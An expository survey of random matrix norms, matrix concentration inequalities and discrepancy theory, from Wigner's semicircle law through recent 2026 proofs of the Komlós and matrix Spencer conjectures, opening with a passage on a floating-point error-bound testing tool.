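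Shi's tool, numoracle, calculates a separate error bound for every output number. The tester writes a short reference program that lists where the kernel rounds and to which format. The tool runs this program in double precision and tracks the possible errors alongside the values. It combines errors from different roundings as the square root of the sum of their squares, but adds repeated copies of one error directly. Errors whose mean is not zero go into a separate worst-case term. For example, some GPU circuits cut off extra digits instead of rounding, which biases their sums towards zero.

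Shi shows why the repeated copies matter. Suppose a kernel rounds a number to bfloat16 with an error of 1/512, multiplies 4,096 ones by the rounded number and adds the products. The total error is exactly 8. Treating the 4,096 errors as independent gives a bound of 1.42, so a test using that bound would reject every correct run, whereas the tool's bound is 17.1.

In the main tests, Shi ran 13 operations from three libraries on two types of GPU. On each type, the tool raised no false alarm in 33,960 runs of correct kernels and harmless variants. Shi also made 124 small harmful changes to the kernels, such as truncating a result instead of rounding it. On one of the GPUs, the tool detected 116 of them, while four sets of fixed tolerances detected between 59 and 83. The tool also detected eight historical accuracy bugs without rejecting the corrected versions.

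On familiar inputs, one set of tolerances tuned with full knowledge of the test results caught 52 of the 53 harmful changes to Liger-Kernel, while the tool caught 50. But on inputs designed to magnify rounding errors, those tolerances rejected 70% of correct runs, while the tool rejected none.

The tool guarantees a false alarm probability of at most one in a million per call, provided that each error has mean zero given the earlier ones. Shi points out that on real hardware a fixed input always produces the same errors, so repeated runs could not confirm this probability. The mean-zero assumption fails for structured inputs, such as arrays of identical values. On some unusual inputs, the tool could not certify a bound and reported 634 calls per GPU as inconclusive.

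Shi therefore included a mode that uses worst-case bounds throughout. In this mode, the tool still caught all 116 harmful changes, although on fewer individual runs. The square root made little difference in most of these kernels because rounding the final output to 16 bits accounted for most of the permitted error. It mattered more in longer calculations. Without the assumption of mean zero, the bounds for multiplying matrices in 4-bit and 8-bit formats were 2.2 to 2.8 times wider. For one historical bug, the tool detected all 20 cases in a half-precision group with the assumption and none without it.

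## The norms of random matrices since 1955

When the entries of a square matrix are random and independent with mean zero, they cancel even for the worst input vector. This isn't obvious, because the operator norm is a maximum over infinitely many input vectors. The matrix stretches the worst input only about twice as much as a typical one.

### The semicircle law

An eigenvector of a square matrix is a vector that the matrix only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. A matrix is symmetric if the entry in row i and column j equals the entry in row j and column i. The operator norm of a symmetric matrix is the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues.

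In 1955, the physicist Eugene Wigner described the eigenvalues of large random symmetric matrices, which he used as models in quantum mechanics. Suppose the entries on and above the diagonal of an n × n symmetric matrix are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. As n grows, a histogram of the n eigenvalues approaches half an ellipse stretching from −2σ√n to 2σ√n, a result known as the semicircle law.

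The semicircle law describes proportions of eigenvalues, so it does not rule out a few strays. With n = 1,024, one eigenvalue is less than 0.1% of the total, but it can determine the norm by itself. For matrices with bounded entries, Füredi and Komlós (1981) showed in *The Eigenvalues of Random Symmetric Matrices* that, with probability tending to 1, no eigenvalue exceeds 2σ√n in absolute value by more than order n^(1/3) ln n.

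Their proof, like Wigner's, uses high powers of the eigenvalues. For even k, the sum of the k-th powers equals the sum of the products

a(i₀, i₁) × a(i₁, i₂) × … × a(iₖ₋₁, i₀),

with one product for each closed walk of k steps among n points. If a walk uses some entry only once, its product averages zero, just as the products of different terms do in the variance calculation. Most of the remaining walks use k/2 different entries twice each and visit k/2 + 1 different points. There are at most n^(k/2+1) ways to choose the points and fewer than 2ᵏ ways to arrange the steps, and each product averages σᵏ. The sum of the k-th powers is therefore on average at most about

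n × (2σ√n)ᵏ.

The largest eigenvalue contributes only part of this sum, so by Markov's inequality it is unlikely to be much above n^(1/k) × 2σ√n. The factor n^(1/k) is close to 1 when k is much larger than ln n. Füredi and Komlós let k grow like n^(1/6), which gives the error of order n^(1/3) ln n.

### Singular values and the fourth moment

For matrices that are not symmetric, Vladimir Marchenko and Leonid Pastur found the corresponding law in 1967. Take a matrix with N rows and n columns, where N is at least n, and independent entries with mean zero and variance 1. Let y = n/N, and let x be a squared singular value divided by N. For large matrices, the histogram of x approaches the density

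√((b − x)(x − a)) / (2πyx), where a = (1 − √y)² and b = (1 + √y)².

Nearly all the singular values therefore lie between √N − √n and √N + √n. For a square matrix, the histogram of the singular values approaches a quarter of an ellipse, from 0 to 2√n.

Geman (1980), in *A Limit Theorem for the Norm of Random Matrices*, showed that the largest singular value also converges to the upper edge, √N + √n, but he had to limit the growth of every moment of the entries (the averages of their powers). The theorem now named after Zhidong Bai and Yong-Quan Yin needs only a finite fourth moment. Vershynin (2010), in *Introduction to the non-asymptotic analysis of random matrices*, states it for independent entries with the same distribution, mean zero and variance 1, and this version also covers the smallest singular value.

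The fourth moment matters because the norm of a matrix is at least as large as any single entry. Suppose the entries are symmetric about zero and exceed x in absolute value with probability 1/x³ for every x above 1. Their variance is 3, but their fourth moment is infinite. In a matrix with a million rows and columns, the upper edge would be 2√3 × 1,000, or about 3,500. But the largest of its 10¹² entries is typically about 10,000 in absolute value.

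Bordenave, Chafaï and García-Zelada (2020) note that a finite fourth moment is both necessary and sufficient for the norm to converge after division by √n. They also prove that the spectral radius, the largest absolute value of an eigenvalue, converges after the same division without this condition. For a square matrix that is not symmetric, the spectral radius is close to √n, half the usual norm.

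### Three matrices of signs

A Hadamard matrix is a square matrix of signs in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. The table compares one example, Sylvester's matrix, with the all-ones matrix and a matrix of independent random signs, each with 1,024 rows and columns.

| | Singular values | Operator norm | Frobenius norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ones | One is 1,024, the rest are 0 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
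| Random signs | Spread from near 0 to about 64 | About 64 | 1,024 |
| Hadamard | All are 32 | 32 | 1,024 |

In each case, the squared singular values add up to 1,048,576, the square of the Frobenius norm. The operator norm is lowest when all the singular values are equal, as in the Hadamard matrix. In the random matrix, about 39% of the singular values exceed 32.

Like the other two, the random matrix stretches a typical input by a factor of about 32. Its maximum stretch is only twice that, but the Frobenius norm gives a bound 16 times the maximum. Computing the operator norm gives the maximum exactly, although other properties of random matrices are much harder to certify.

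The Bai–Yin theorem describes a limit, so it guarantees nothing at n = 1,024. Vershynin quotes a theorem by Yehoram Gordon that covers matrices of every size with standard normal entries. The average norm of an N × n matrix is at most √N + √n, and the probability that the norm exceeds this bound by t or more is at most exp(−t²/2). A 1,024 × 1,024 matrix of such entries therefore has norm above 70 with probability less than 2 in 100 million.

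### A proof with finitely many test vectors

A weaker bound for random signs needs only Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound. The norm of an n × n matrix A is the largest value of

u₁v₁a₁₁ + u₁v₂a₁₂ + … + uₙvₙaₙₙ

over all vectors u and v of length 1. For fixed u and v, this is a sum of n² independent terms. The term with entry aᵢⱼ has range 2|uᵢvⱼ|, and the squares of these ranges add up to 4. By Hoeffding's inequality, the sum reaches ±t with probability at most 2 exp(−t²/2), whatever n is.

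A union bound cannot cover infinitely many pairs of vectors, so the proof uses only vectors from a net, a finite set of unit vectors such that every unit vector lies within distance 1/4 of one of them. To build the net, we keep adding unit vectors more than 1/4 away from all the earlier ones until no more fit. Balls of radius 1/8 around the chosen vectors do not overlap, and all lie inside a ball of radius 9/8. In n dimensions, volume is proportional to the n-th power of the radius, so the net contains at most 9ⁿ vectors.

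Using only net vectors underestimates the norm by at most a constant factor. Let v be a unit vector for which Av has length equal to the norm of A, and let v′ be a net vector within 1/4 of v. Then A(v − v′) has length at most 1/4 of the norm, so Av′ has length at least 3/4 of the norm. Similarly, some net vector u′ has an inner product with Av′ of at least 3/4 of the length of Av′. The sum for u′ and v′ is therefore at least 9/16 of the norm.

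There are at most 81ⁿ pairs of net vectors. With t = 3√n, the chance that any of their sums reaches ±t is at most

2 × 81ⁿ × exp(−4.5n),

which tends to zero because ln 81 is about 4.39. Otherwise, the norm is at most 16/9 × 3√n, or about 5.3√n. For n = 1,024, this gives a bound of 171, with a failure probability below 10⁻⁴⁶.

The true norm is about 64, so the bound is 2.7 times too large. A finer net lowers the constant from 5.3 to about 4.3, but this argument cannot bring it down to 2. The version in *Recent developments in non-asymptotic theory of random matrices* (2013) uses coarser nets, with distance 1/2, which are enough to prove the right order.

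The union bound requires each sum to exceed its limit with probability below 81⁻ⁿ, so the limit must be about 3√n standard deviations. If u and v both have entries ±1/√n, the sum has n² terms of size 1/n. Its standard deviation is 1 and its worst case is n, so a limit of 3√n is still far below the worst case when n is large. In the earlier example with 2ⁿ sign patterns, each sum has only n random signs and its worst case is √n standard deviations, so the maximum over the patterns can reach the worst case, with no cancellation.

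With more rows for the same number of columns, the ratio of the worst-case stretch to the typical stretch gets even closer to 1. A random sign matrix with 16,384 rows and 1,024 columns stretches a typical vector by a factor of 128, and every vector by a factor between about 96 and 160.

### Matrix Bernstein

The net argument above needs independent entries. Many random matrices do not have them, such as a matrix made from randomly chosen columns of a fixed data table. The matrix Bernstein inequality covers any sum of independent random matrices with mean zero, even if the entries within each matrix depend on each other. According to Tropp's *Applied Random Matrix Theory* (2026), Roberto Oliveira found it in late 2009 and Tropp found it independently in early 2010.

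Suppose that no matrix in the sum has norm above K, and let Sᵀ be S with its rows and columns exchanged. Let V be the larger of the norms of E[SSᵀ] and E[SᵀS]. If S has d₁ rows and d₂ columns, then

E[norm of S] ≤ √(2V ln(d₁ + d₂)) + (K/3) ln(d₁ + d₂).

The proof follows the exponential method for ordinary sums, but exp(A + B) can differ from exp(A) × exp(B) when the matrices A and B do not commute (AB ≠ BA). Tropp avoided this difficulty with an inequality for traces (sums of eigenvalues) that relies on a 1973 theorem by Elliott Lieb. The logarithm appears because the proof bounds the largest eigenvalue of an exponential by the sum of all its eigenvalues, which allows for the case where all are equally large.

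To apply the inequality, we write the random sign matrix as a sum of 1,048,576 matrices, each with one non-zero entry. Then K = 1 and V = 1,024, and the bound is 127.5, twice the true norm. For a matrix with a million rows and columns, the bound is about 2.7 times the true norm.

Tropp's applications include stochastic rounding. If a computer stochastically and independently rounds each entry of a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix to a grid with spacing g, each error has mean zero, variance at most g²/4 and size at most g. The matrix Bernstein inequality bounds the average norm of the error matrix by about 65g, while the worst-case bound is 1,024g.

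### When the logarithm disappears

The logarithm in the matrix Bernstein bound is necessary for some matrices. One example is a 1,024 × 1,024 diagonal matrix whose diagonal entries are independent standard normal variables. V is 1, but the norm is the largest absolute value of the diagonal entries, which is about 3.4 on average. The bound's second term is unnecessary for normal entries, and the first term gives 3.9.

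Bandeira, Boedihardjo and van Handel (2021), in *Matrix Concentration Inequalities and Free Probability*, found a general condition under which the logarithm disappears from the leading term. They write a symmetric d × d matrix as g₁A₁ + g₂A₂ + …, where the g's are independent standard normal variables and the A's are fixed symmetric matrices. This form allows any pattern of variances and correlations between normal entries with mean zero. Let c² be the operator norm of the d² × d² table of covariances between the entries. Then, for some constant C that does not depend on the matrix,

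E[norm] ≤ 2√V + C × √(c√V) × (ln d)^(3/4).

The second term is negligible if c/√V is much smaller than 1/(ln d)^1.5. For a symmetric matrix of independent standard normal entries, √V is about √d and c is about 1.4, so this holds for large d. For the diagonal matrix, c and √V are both 1, so the new bound is no improvement.

The reason is how the A's pair up in the average of a high power of the matrix. In the fourth power, the possible patterns are AABB, ABBA and ABAB, and the two pairs cross only in ABAB. If the matrices commute, ABAB equals AABB, so crossing pairs contribute as much as the others. In a matrix of independent entries, crossing pairs correspond to walks that visit fewer points, so they contribute little. Free probability, a theory of non-commuting random quantities developed by Dan Voiculescu, leaves them out completely.

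There are 654,729,075 ways to pair 20 factors, but only 16,796 without crossings. The total number of pairings grows so quickly with the power that it produces the logarithm. The number without crossings stays below 2ᵏ for the k-th power, like the number of walk patterns in Füredi and Komlós's proof, which gives the bound 2√V. The quantity c limits how much the crossing pairs can add.

Bandeira and colleagues show that about (ln d)⁴ random entries per row are enough to meet the condition, even if all the others are zero. Their results also extend to sums of independent matrices that are not Gaussian, with further error terms that are small when no single matrix in the sum is large.

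These improvements may not help at moderate sizes. For a square matrix of independent standard normal entries, Tropp compares the older bound, √(2d ln(2d)), with a refined one whose leading term is 2√d. At d = 1,024, the older bound is 125 and the refined one is 64 plus about 31 times an unspecified constant, so the refined bound is tighter only if the constant is below 2. At d = 1,000,000, it is tighter for any constant up to about 12. Tropp also notes that the refined bounds can be hard to use because people often lack detailed information about the covariances.

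### Outlying singular values

A common mean makes the entries of a matrix aligned. If every entry has mean μ, the matrix is the sum of a random part with mean zero and μ times the all-ones matrix. The norm of the first part grows like √n and the norm of the second is μn. Füredi and Komlós proved that for symmetric matrices with bounded entries and a fixed positive μ, exactly one eigenvalue leaves the range of the semicircle. If the diagonal has the same mean, this eigenvalue is close to

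μn + σ²/μ,

and its variance is about 2σ², however large the matrix is.

When μ shrinks as n grows, the outlier can disappear. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi found the general threshold for eigenvalues in *The eigenvalues and eigenvectors of finite, low rank perturbations* (2009) and for singular values in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations* (2011). Suppose a fixed matrix of rank one, in which every row is a multiple of the same vector, is added to an n × n matrix of independent standard normal entries. If the added matrix has norm θ√n with θ at most 1, the norm of the sum stays close to 2√n. If θ is above 1, one singular value separates from the rest and lies close to (θ + 1/θ)√n.

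The threshold comes from an equation for the position of the outlier. Divide all singular values by √n, and let t range over those of the random part. An outlier at z has to satisfy

average of z/(z² − t²) = 1/θ.

For a square matrix, the left-hand side is 1 at the edge, z = 2, and falls as z increases, so the equation has no solution beyond the edge when θ is below 1. For larger θ, the solution is z = θ + 1/θ.

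A common mean μ corresponds to θ = μ√n, so the threshold is μ = 1/√n, or about 0.031 for n = 1,024. The last column of the table gives the squared cosine of the angle between the all-ones vector and the input that the matrix stretches most. The value is 1 when the two are parallel.

| Mean μ of each entry | Norm of the mean part | Norm of the whole matrix | Squared cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 64 | 0 |
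| 0.02 | 20 | 64 | 0 |
| 0.031 | 32 | 64 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 51 | 71 | 0.61 |
| 0.1 | 102 | 112 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 512 | 514 | 0.996 |

At the threshold, the mean part has half the norm of the random part but leaves the norm of the whole matrix almost unchanged. A mean of 0.02 is nevertheless easy to detect by adding up all the entries. Their total is about 21,000, with a standard deviation of 1,024, so it lies 20 standard deviations from zero. The sum measures only the all-ones direction, whereas the norm is the maximum stretch over all directions. Random entries alone produce a stretch of 64 in some of them.

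## Choosing the signs: discrepancy theory since 1981

Discrepancy theory studies how small sums can be made by choosing the signs of their terms. This is easy for a single sum of equal terms, because half can be positive and half negative, but it becomes hard when the same choice of signs has to keep many sums small at once.

Given n elements and m sets of these elements, a colouring gives every element a sign, +1 or −1. The imbalance of a set is the absolute value of the sum of its elements' signs. Each colouring has a largest imbalance among the m sets, and the discrepancy of the sets is the smallest such value over all 2ⁿ colourings.

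Random signs already do fairly well. Each of the m sets has at most n elements, so Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound show that some colouring keeps every imbalance below about √(2n ln(2m)). With a million elements and a million sets, the bound is about 5,400. A sharper inequality could not remove the logarithm, because for most collections of n sets, random signs produce an imbalance of order √(n ln n).

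### Spencer's theorem

In 1985, Joel Spencer proved that n sets on n elements always have discrepancy at most 6√n. Hollom (2026), in *Proving the Komlós conjecture slowly*, notes that Efim Gluskin found the same result, apart from the constant, independently in the Soviet Union. Spencer's bound beats the random-signs bound only when n exceeds about 33 million, but its advantage then grows without limit. *Discrepancy Minimization via Regularization* (2022) explains that Spencer's proof uses correlations between the sets, which the union bound ignores.

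Spencer used partial colouring, a method that József Beck pioneered in 1981. Each round colours a fixed fraction of the elements, using the difference between two full colourings.

To find these two colourings, divide the number line into intervals of width 5√n, with one interval centred at zero. For each of the 2ⁿ colourings, record which interval contains each set's sum. Under random signs, a set's sum has standard deviation at most √n, so for large n it lies in the central interval about 99% of the time. Recording one set's interval therefore takes at most about 0.11 bits of information on average, and recording all n takes at most 0.11n bits. Some record must then have probability at least 2^(−0.11n), so at least 2^(0.89n) colourings share it.

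Fewer than 2^(0.89n) colourings differ from any given one of these colourings on 30% of the elements or less, so another colouring with the same record must differ from it on more than 30%. Subtracting one from the other and halving the result gives a partial colouring. Elements on which the two agree get 0 and stay uncoloured, and the others get +1 or −1. Each set's two sums lie in the same interval, so they differ by at most 5√n, and the set's imbalance in the partial colouring is at most 2.5√n.

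A single random colouring typically leaves the sums of about 1% of the largest sets outside the central interval. Subtracting one colouring from the other largely cancels these outlying sums, because they occur in the same sets and have similar values in both colourings.

The next round repeats the argument on the uncoloured elements. The number of sets stays the same, so the intervals must become wider relative to the standard deviation, but the standard deviation shrinks faster than this ratio grows. If 3% of the elements remain after ten rounds, there are about 35 sets per remaining element. The limit on each imbalance is then 3.7 standard deviations instead of 2.5, but a standard deviation is only 0.17√n, so the round adds about 0.6√n. The total over all rounds is a constant times √n, and Spencer's tighter calculation gives the constant 6.

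### Why the bound cannot be much smaller

Hadamard matrices show that √n is the right order. Sylvester's matrix with 1,024 rows multiplies the length of every vector by exactly 32. If we multiply the matrix by any vector of 1,024 signs, the squares of the resulting 1,024 sums add up to 1,024², so at least one sum has size 32 or more.

Some signs achieve this minimum. One example is the list of 1,024 signs formed by writing the 32 rows of the 32 × 32 Sylvester matrix one after another. With these signs, all 1,024 sums equal 32 or −32.

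| Choice of the 1,024 signs | Largest of the 1,024 sums |
|---|---|
| Best possible | 32 |
| Random | About 110 |
| Copy of one row | 1,024 |

To turn the rows of ±1 entries into sets, let the i-th set contain the elements where the i-th row has a +1. The first row is all ones, so the first set contains every element. Each row's sum is twice the sum over its set minus the sum over all the elements, so if every imbalance is at most D, no row's sum exceeds 3D. The discrepancy of these n sets is therefore at least √n/3.

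### Finding a good colouring

Spencer's proof counts colourings without showing how to find the right two. He conjectured that finding such colourings efficiently had inherent limits, but Nikhil Bansal disproved this in 2010 with a polynomial-time algorithm that matches Spencer's bound up to a constant. Hollom points out that Bansal's analysis still relied on the earlier existence proof. Shachar Lovett and Raghu Meka removed this dependence in 2012.

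Their algorithm starts with every element at 0 and takes small random steps. When an element gets close to +1 or −1, the algorithm stops changing it. When a set's sum gets close to its limit, all later steps are orthogonal to that set, so its sum stops changing too, as *Constructive Discrepancy Minimization with Hereditary L2 Guarantees* (2017) describes. Suppose the i-th set may reach an imbalance of λᵢ times the square root of its size. According to *Discrepancy Theory* (2026), the walk can colour at least half the elements if

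exp(−λ₁²/16) + … + exp(−λₘ²/16) ≤ n/16.

For n sets, a limit of λ = 6.7 is enough. The sum of the failure probabilities can grow with n, because many sets can reach their limits as long as enough directions remain free for the walk. A union bound would require that sum to be below 1.

These algorithms guarantee order √n, but a particular collection of sets may have a much smaller discrepancy. Charikar, Newman and Nikolov, in *Tight Hardness Results for Minimizing Discrepancy*, proved that it is NP-hard to distinguish discrepancy zero from discrepancy of order √n, even when the number of sets is only proportional to n. An efficient method for an NP-hard problem would also solve thousands of other problems that have no known efficient method. Unless such a method exists, no efficient algorithm can always get below a certain multiple of √n, even when a perfectly balanced colouring exists and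 would be easy to check.

### The Beck–Fiala and Komlós problems

In 1981, Beck and Tibor Fiala proved that if no element belongs to more than t sets, the discrepancy is at most 2t − 1. Unlike Spencer's bound, which grows with the number of elements, this one does not depend on how many elements or sets there are.

Their proof also starts with every element at 0. An element is free until it reaches +1 or −1, and a set is large if it has more than t free elements. Each free element belongs to at most t sets, so there are fewer large sets than free elements. The free elements can therefore move in some direction that leaves the sum of every large set unchanged. They move in that direction until one of them reaches +1 or −1, and then the process repeats. When a set stops being large, its sum is still 0 and it has at most t free elements. Each of these can change by less than 2 from then on,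 so the final imbalance is a whole number below 2t.

Beck and Fiala conjectured that the right order is √t, as random cancellation among t terms might suggest. In the early 1980s, János Komlós proposed a more general conjecture. It states that for any vectors of length at most 1, one can choose signs so that every coordinate of the signed sum is bounded in absolute value by a constant that does not depend on the number of vectors or coordinates. The Beck–Fiala conjecture would follow by representing each element as a vector with one coordinate per set, equal to 1/√t if the element is in the set and 0 otherwise, which makes the vector's length at most 1.

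Random vectors gave one reason to doubt the Komlós conjecture. If n perpendicular unit vectors point in random directions and the signs are fixed in advance, the coordinates of the signed sum behave like normal draws, and the largest is about √(2 ln n). D. Hajela conjectured in 1988 that for some vectors, every choice of signs would give a value of this order. But the argument from random vectors shows only that most of the 2ⁿ choices give a value this large. Haotian Jiang told Quanta Magazine (2026) that it was "really astonishing" that the constant should not depend on the dimension.

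| Year | Bound on the largest coordinate | Proved by |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Order ln n | Spencer |
| 1998 | Order √(ln n) | Wojciech Banaszczyk |
| 2025 | Order (ln n)^(1/4), times a power of ln ln n | Bansal and Jiang |
| 2026 | Order (ln n)^(1/4) | E. Ercan |
| 2026 | 7.52 | Guo, Fang and Lu |

Banaszczyk proved that if some vectors each have length at most 1/5, and a convex region contains a vector of independent standard normal entries with probability at least 1/2, then some signed sum of the vectors lies in the region. With a million coordinates, the region can be a cube in which each coordinate ranges from about -5 to 5. Scaling up by a factor of 5 shows that vectors of length at most 1 have a signed sum whose coordinates are all at most about 25 in absolute value.

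### The proof of September 2026

*Vector Balancing via Directional Total Variation* (Guo, Fang and Lu, 2026) proves the Komlós conjecture with the constant 3√(2π), or about 7.52. Guo, Fang and Lu credit an AI system called the Odin Automatic AI Research Agent with discovering the proof. For the Beck–Fiala problem, this gives a bound of 7.52√t, which improves on 2t − 1 for t ≥ 16.

Karingula and Lovett (2026), in *An elementary proof of the Komlós conjecture*, simplified the argument but raised the constant to 36. They start with a probability distribution that has mean zero and lies inside the cube of points whose coordinates are all between −36 and 36. They then aim to move the mean to a signed sum of the vectors while keeping the whole distribution in the cube. The mean then lies in the cube too, so every coordinate of the signed sum is between −36 and 36.

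For one vector v, we split the cloud into two equal copies and shift one by 3v and the other by −3v, which leaves the centre of mass unchanged. All the mass must then return to places that the original cloud occupied, with each piece moving by 3v or −3v. If the original cloud overlaps enough with a copy of itself shifted by 6v, at least a third of the mass can return in either direction. The rest may be able to return in only one direction, and its return moves the centre of mass by av for some a between −2 and 2. The flexible third can add any shift from −v to v, so the total shift can be made exactly v or −v.

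To handle all the vectors, the proof makes every split first and then undoes them in reverse order. An extra coordinate for each split keeps the flexible share at least a third.

The proof also requires a starting cloud that overlaps enough with its shifted copies for any number of coordinates. Karingula and Lovett take the square root of the cloud's density, square its rate of change in the direction of v, and integrate. Products of terms from different coordinates integrate to zero, just as they average to zero in the variance of a sum of coin tosses. The remaining terms add up to a multiple of the squared length of v that does not depend on the number of coordinates.

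Karingula and Lovett report that a colleague has since formalized their proof in Lean. The best constant is now known to be below 6.84, and D. Kunisky's examples show that it is at least 1 + √2, or about 2.41.

These proofs did not provide an efficient way to find the signs. *Vector Balancing in Polynomial Time* (Guo, Fang and Lu, 2026) gave the first polynomial-time algorithm, with a bound of 8,272. *Fast Spectral Signing for Vector Balancing* (2026) reduced the bound to 99, and *Tighter bounds on Komlós discrepancy* (2026) reduced it to 37.54.

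These algorithms, like Lovett and Meka's, can fail if too many sums approach their limits while few elements are still free. Bansal (2026), in *On the Guo-Fang-Lu Algorithm for Komlós Discrepancy*, explains how the new method prevents this. The method gives each sum a weight that grows exponentially as the sum nears its limit, then builds a matrix from the weighted sums. Keeping the operator norm of this matrix at most 1 ensures that the number of sums near their limits is at most an eighth of the number of free elements, whichever elements are free.

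When a collection is split evenly, each half is also a good summary of the whole. *The Komlós Problem in Matrix-Multiplication Time* (2026) lists applications to condensing large datasets, approximating the attention calculation in neural networks and assigning experimental subjects to groups.

### Signs for matrices

The matrix Spencer problem replaces the elements with n symmetric n × n matrices, each of operator norm at most 1. The goal is to choose signs that keep the norm of the signed sum at order √n. Inequalities like matrix Bernstein show that random signs give order √(n ln n). If all the matrices are diagonal, each diagonal position is a separate sum of numbers, and Spencer's theorem solves the problem.

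Bansal, Jiang and Meka had proved the matrix Spencer conjecture for matrices of rank up to about n/(ln n)³, using Bandeira and colleagues' bounds from free probability. Akbas and Sra (2026), in *A Proof of the Matrix Spencer Conjecture*, then proved the full conjecture and showed how to find the signs efficiently. They multiply the matrices by independent normal variables instead of signs, and show that for any constant c > 0, the sum has norm at most C√n with probability at least e^(−cn), where C depends only on c. This probability is tiny, but it is large enough for partial colouring to work.

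A stronger version of the conjecture fails. Let V be the operator norm of the sum of the squared matrices. V is at most n and often much smaller, and random signs give a bound of order √(V ln n). Afonso Bandeira asked in 2016 whether some choice of signs always gives a bound of order √V. *GPT, the Counterexample Machine* (2026) reports that the AI model GPT-5.5 Pro found a counterexample in May 2026.

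### Sums that no choice can keep bounded

The Komlós theorem bounds only the final sum. If the vectors come in a fixed order, no constant bound holds for every partial sum. Hollom presents a counterexample by S. Kintali, which forces two coordinates to be large at the same time and then rotates the plane they span by 45 degrees. One coordinate is then √2 times larger, and repeating the construction makes it as large as we like.

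Paul Erdős asked a similar question about an infinite list of signs x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on. For every whole number d, consider the sums

x_d + x_(2d) + … + x_(md)

for every m. Can one choose the signs so that all these sums stay below some constant in absolute value?

A limit of 1 fails at the twelfth sign. A sum of an even number of signs is even, so under this limit it must be 0, and the terms must cancel in consecutive pairs. We can assume x₁ = 1, since reversing every sign doesn't change the size of any sum. The pairs for d = 1 and d = 2 then give x₂ = −1, x₄ = 1 and x₃ = −1. For d = 3, the first pair gives x₆ = 1, so x₅ = −1. For d = 5, the first pair gives x₁₀ = 1, so x₉ = −1. Then x₁₂ must be −1 to cancel x₁₀ among the multiples of 2, but +1 to cancel x₉ among the multiples of 3. *Erdős and Arithmetic Progressions* (2015) gives a list of 11 signs that satisfies the limit.

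If the sums are allowed to grow slowly, a simple rule gives signs for the whole infinite list. The sign xₙ is +1 if n, with all its factors of 3 removed, leaves remainder 1 on division by 3, and −1 if it leaves remainder 2. The sum of the first N signs is then the number of ones when N is written in base 3. The sign of a product is the product of the signs, so the sums along the multiples of any d are the same up to an overall change of sign. None of these sums of at most a million terms exceeds 13 in absolute value, whereas a million random signs typically have a sum of about 1,000 in absolute value.

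The growth is logarithmic, but Tao (2015) proved in *The Erdős discrepancy problem* that no list of signs keeps the sums bounded. Frantzikinakis (2019), in *Good Weights for the Erdős Discrepancy Problem*, extended the result to some weighted sums of signs.

### Estimating sums whose signs an optimizer chose

A heuristic estimate that assumes unrelated signs can be far too high or far too low if an optimizer chose the signs. In the example with Sylvester's matrix, an optimizer can make the largest sum less than a third, or more than nine times, its typical size under random signs.

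Random sampling almost never matches what an optimizer finds. Suppose 10,000 elements belong to 100 separate sets of 100. An optimizer can easily make every imbalance zero, but the probability that random signs keep all 100 imbalances at 10 or less is about 2 in 10¹⁴. For the Komlós problem, Hollom quotes Akbas and Sra's lower bound on the probability that random signs keep every coordinate below C. For large enough C, the bound is e^(−an/C²) for some constant a, and examples like this one show that the exponent has the right order.

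But signs chosen to make some sums small may not make other sums small. If a new set includes each of the 10,000 elements with probability 1/2, its imbalance under the perfectly balanced colouring is typically about 50, only slightly better than the 71 that random signs would give.

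## Certifying that a random instance is typical, since 1988

Discrepancy theory studies how to choose signs that keep sums small. In many optimization problems, the goal is instead to choose signs that make a sum as large as possible, so a worst-case bound must hold for every choice of signs. When the problem is random, we can ask separately whether such a bound holds for most instances, whether a short proof of it exists for a given instance, and whether an efficient algorithm can find that proof.

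### The best signs for a Gaussian matrix

Let W be a symmetric n × n matrix whose entries on and above the diagonal are independent normal variables with mean zero and variance 1/n off the diagonal and 2/n on it. For a vector x with n entries, each 1 or −1, let x′Wx be the sum of xᵢWᵢⱼxⱼ over all i and j. Finding the x that maximizes x′Wx/n is the optimization problem of the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, which physicists introduced in 1975 to study disordered magnets.

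For n = 10,000, the sum has 100 million terms, most of them about 0.01 in size.

| | Value of x′Wx/n at n = 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Typical size for random signs | 0.014 |
| True maximum | About 1.53 |
| Union bound, true of nearly all matrices | 1.67 |
| Bound from the largest eigenvalue | 2 |
| Bound from the triangle inequality | 80 |
| Bound from the Frobenius norm | 100 |

The true maximum comes from a formula that Giorgio Parisi conjectured in 1979 and Michel Talagrand proved in 2006. The union bound gives an upper limit much more simply. For any fixed x, x′Wx is a normal variable with variance 2n, and there are 2ⁿ choices of x, so the maximum of x′Wx/n is unlikely to exceed 2√(ln 2), or about 1.67. At n = 10,000, fewer than one matrix in 10¹²⁷ has a maximum above 1.7.

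This answers the first question for a limit of 1.7, but it proves nothing about a particular matrix, which might be an exception. The union bound gives no way to check this except trying all 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ sign vectors.

The largest eigenvalue of W does give a provable upper bound for each matrix. Since x has length √n, x′Wx/n is at most this eigenvalue, which is typically close to 2 by the semicircle law. The bound still holds if W is an exception with a larger maximum. *Computational Hardness of Certifying Bounds on Constrained PCA Problems* (Bandeira, Kunisky and Wein, 2019) defines certification by the requirement that the algorithm output a valid upper bound for every matrix, however unlikely. The aim is to make that bound small for most matrices.

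### Finding signs without certifying them

An optimization algorithm bounds the maximum from below by finding a vector of signs x that makes x′Wx large. A simple one takes the signs of the entries of the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. The squared cosine of the angle between x and this eigenvector is about 2/π, and the contributions of the other eigenvectors nearly cancel, so x′Wx/n is about 2 × 2/π, or 1.27.

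*Optimization of the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick Hamiltonian* (Montanari, 2018) gave an algorithm that, for any fixed ε > 0, gets within a factor 1 − ε of the maximum in C(ε)n² steps, with probability tending to 1. The algorithm represents the undecided signs as real numbers and updates them in small steps. Each step multiplies by the matrix, applies a function to each coordinate separately and corrects for having used the same matrix before. The algorithm turns the numbers into signs only at the end.

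Montanari's guarantee relied on an unproved assumption from physics, full replica symmetry breaking. Parisi's formula minimizes an expression over non-decreasing functions, and the assumption is roughly that the minimizing function has no flat stretches before it reaches its final value. Lopatto (2026), in *Full replica symmetry breaking in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model*, proves this for every temperature below the critical one. Chen (2026), in *FRSB in the SK spin glass*, extends the result to temperature zero, which corresponds to the maximum itself. Chen's manuscript names ChatGPT 5.6 as its real author.

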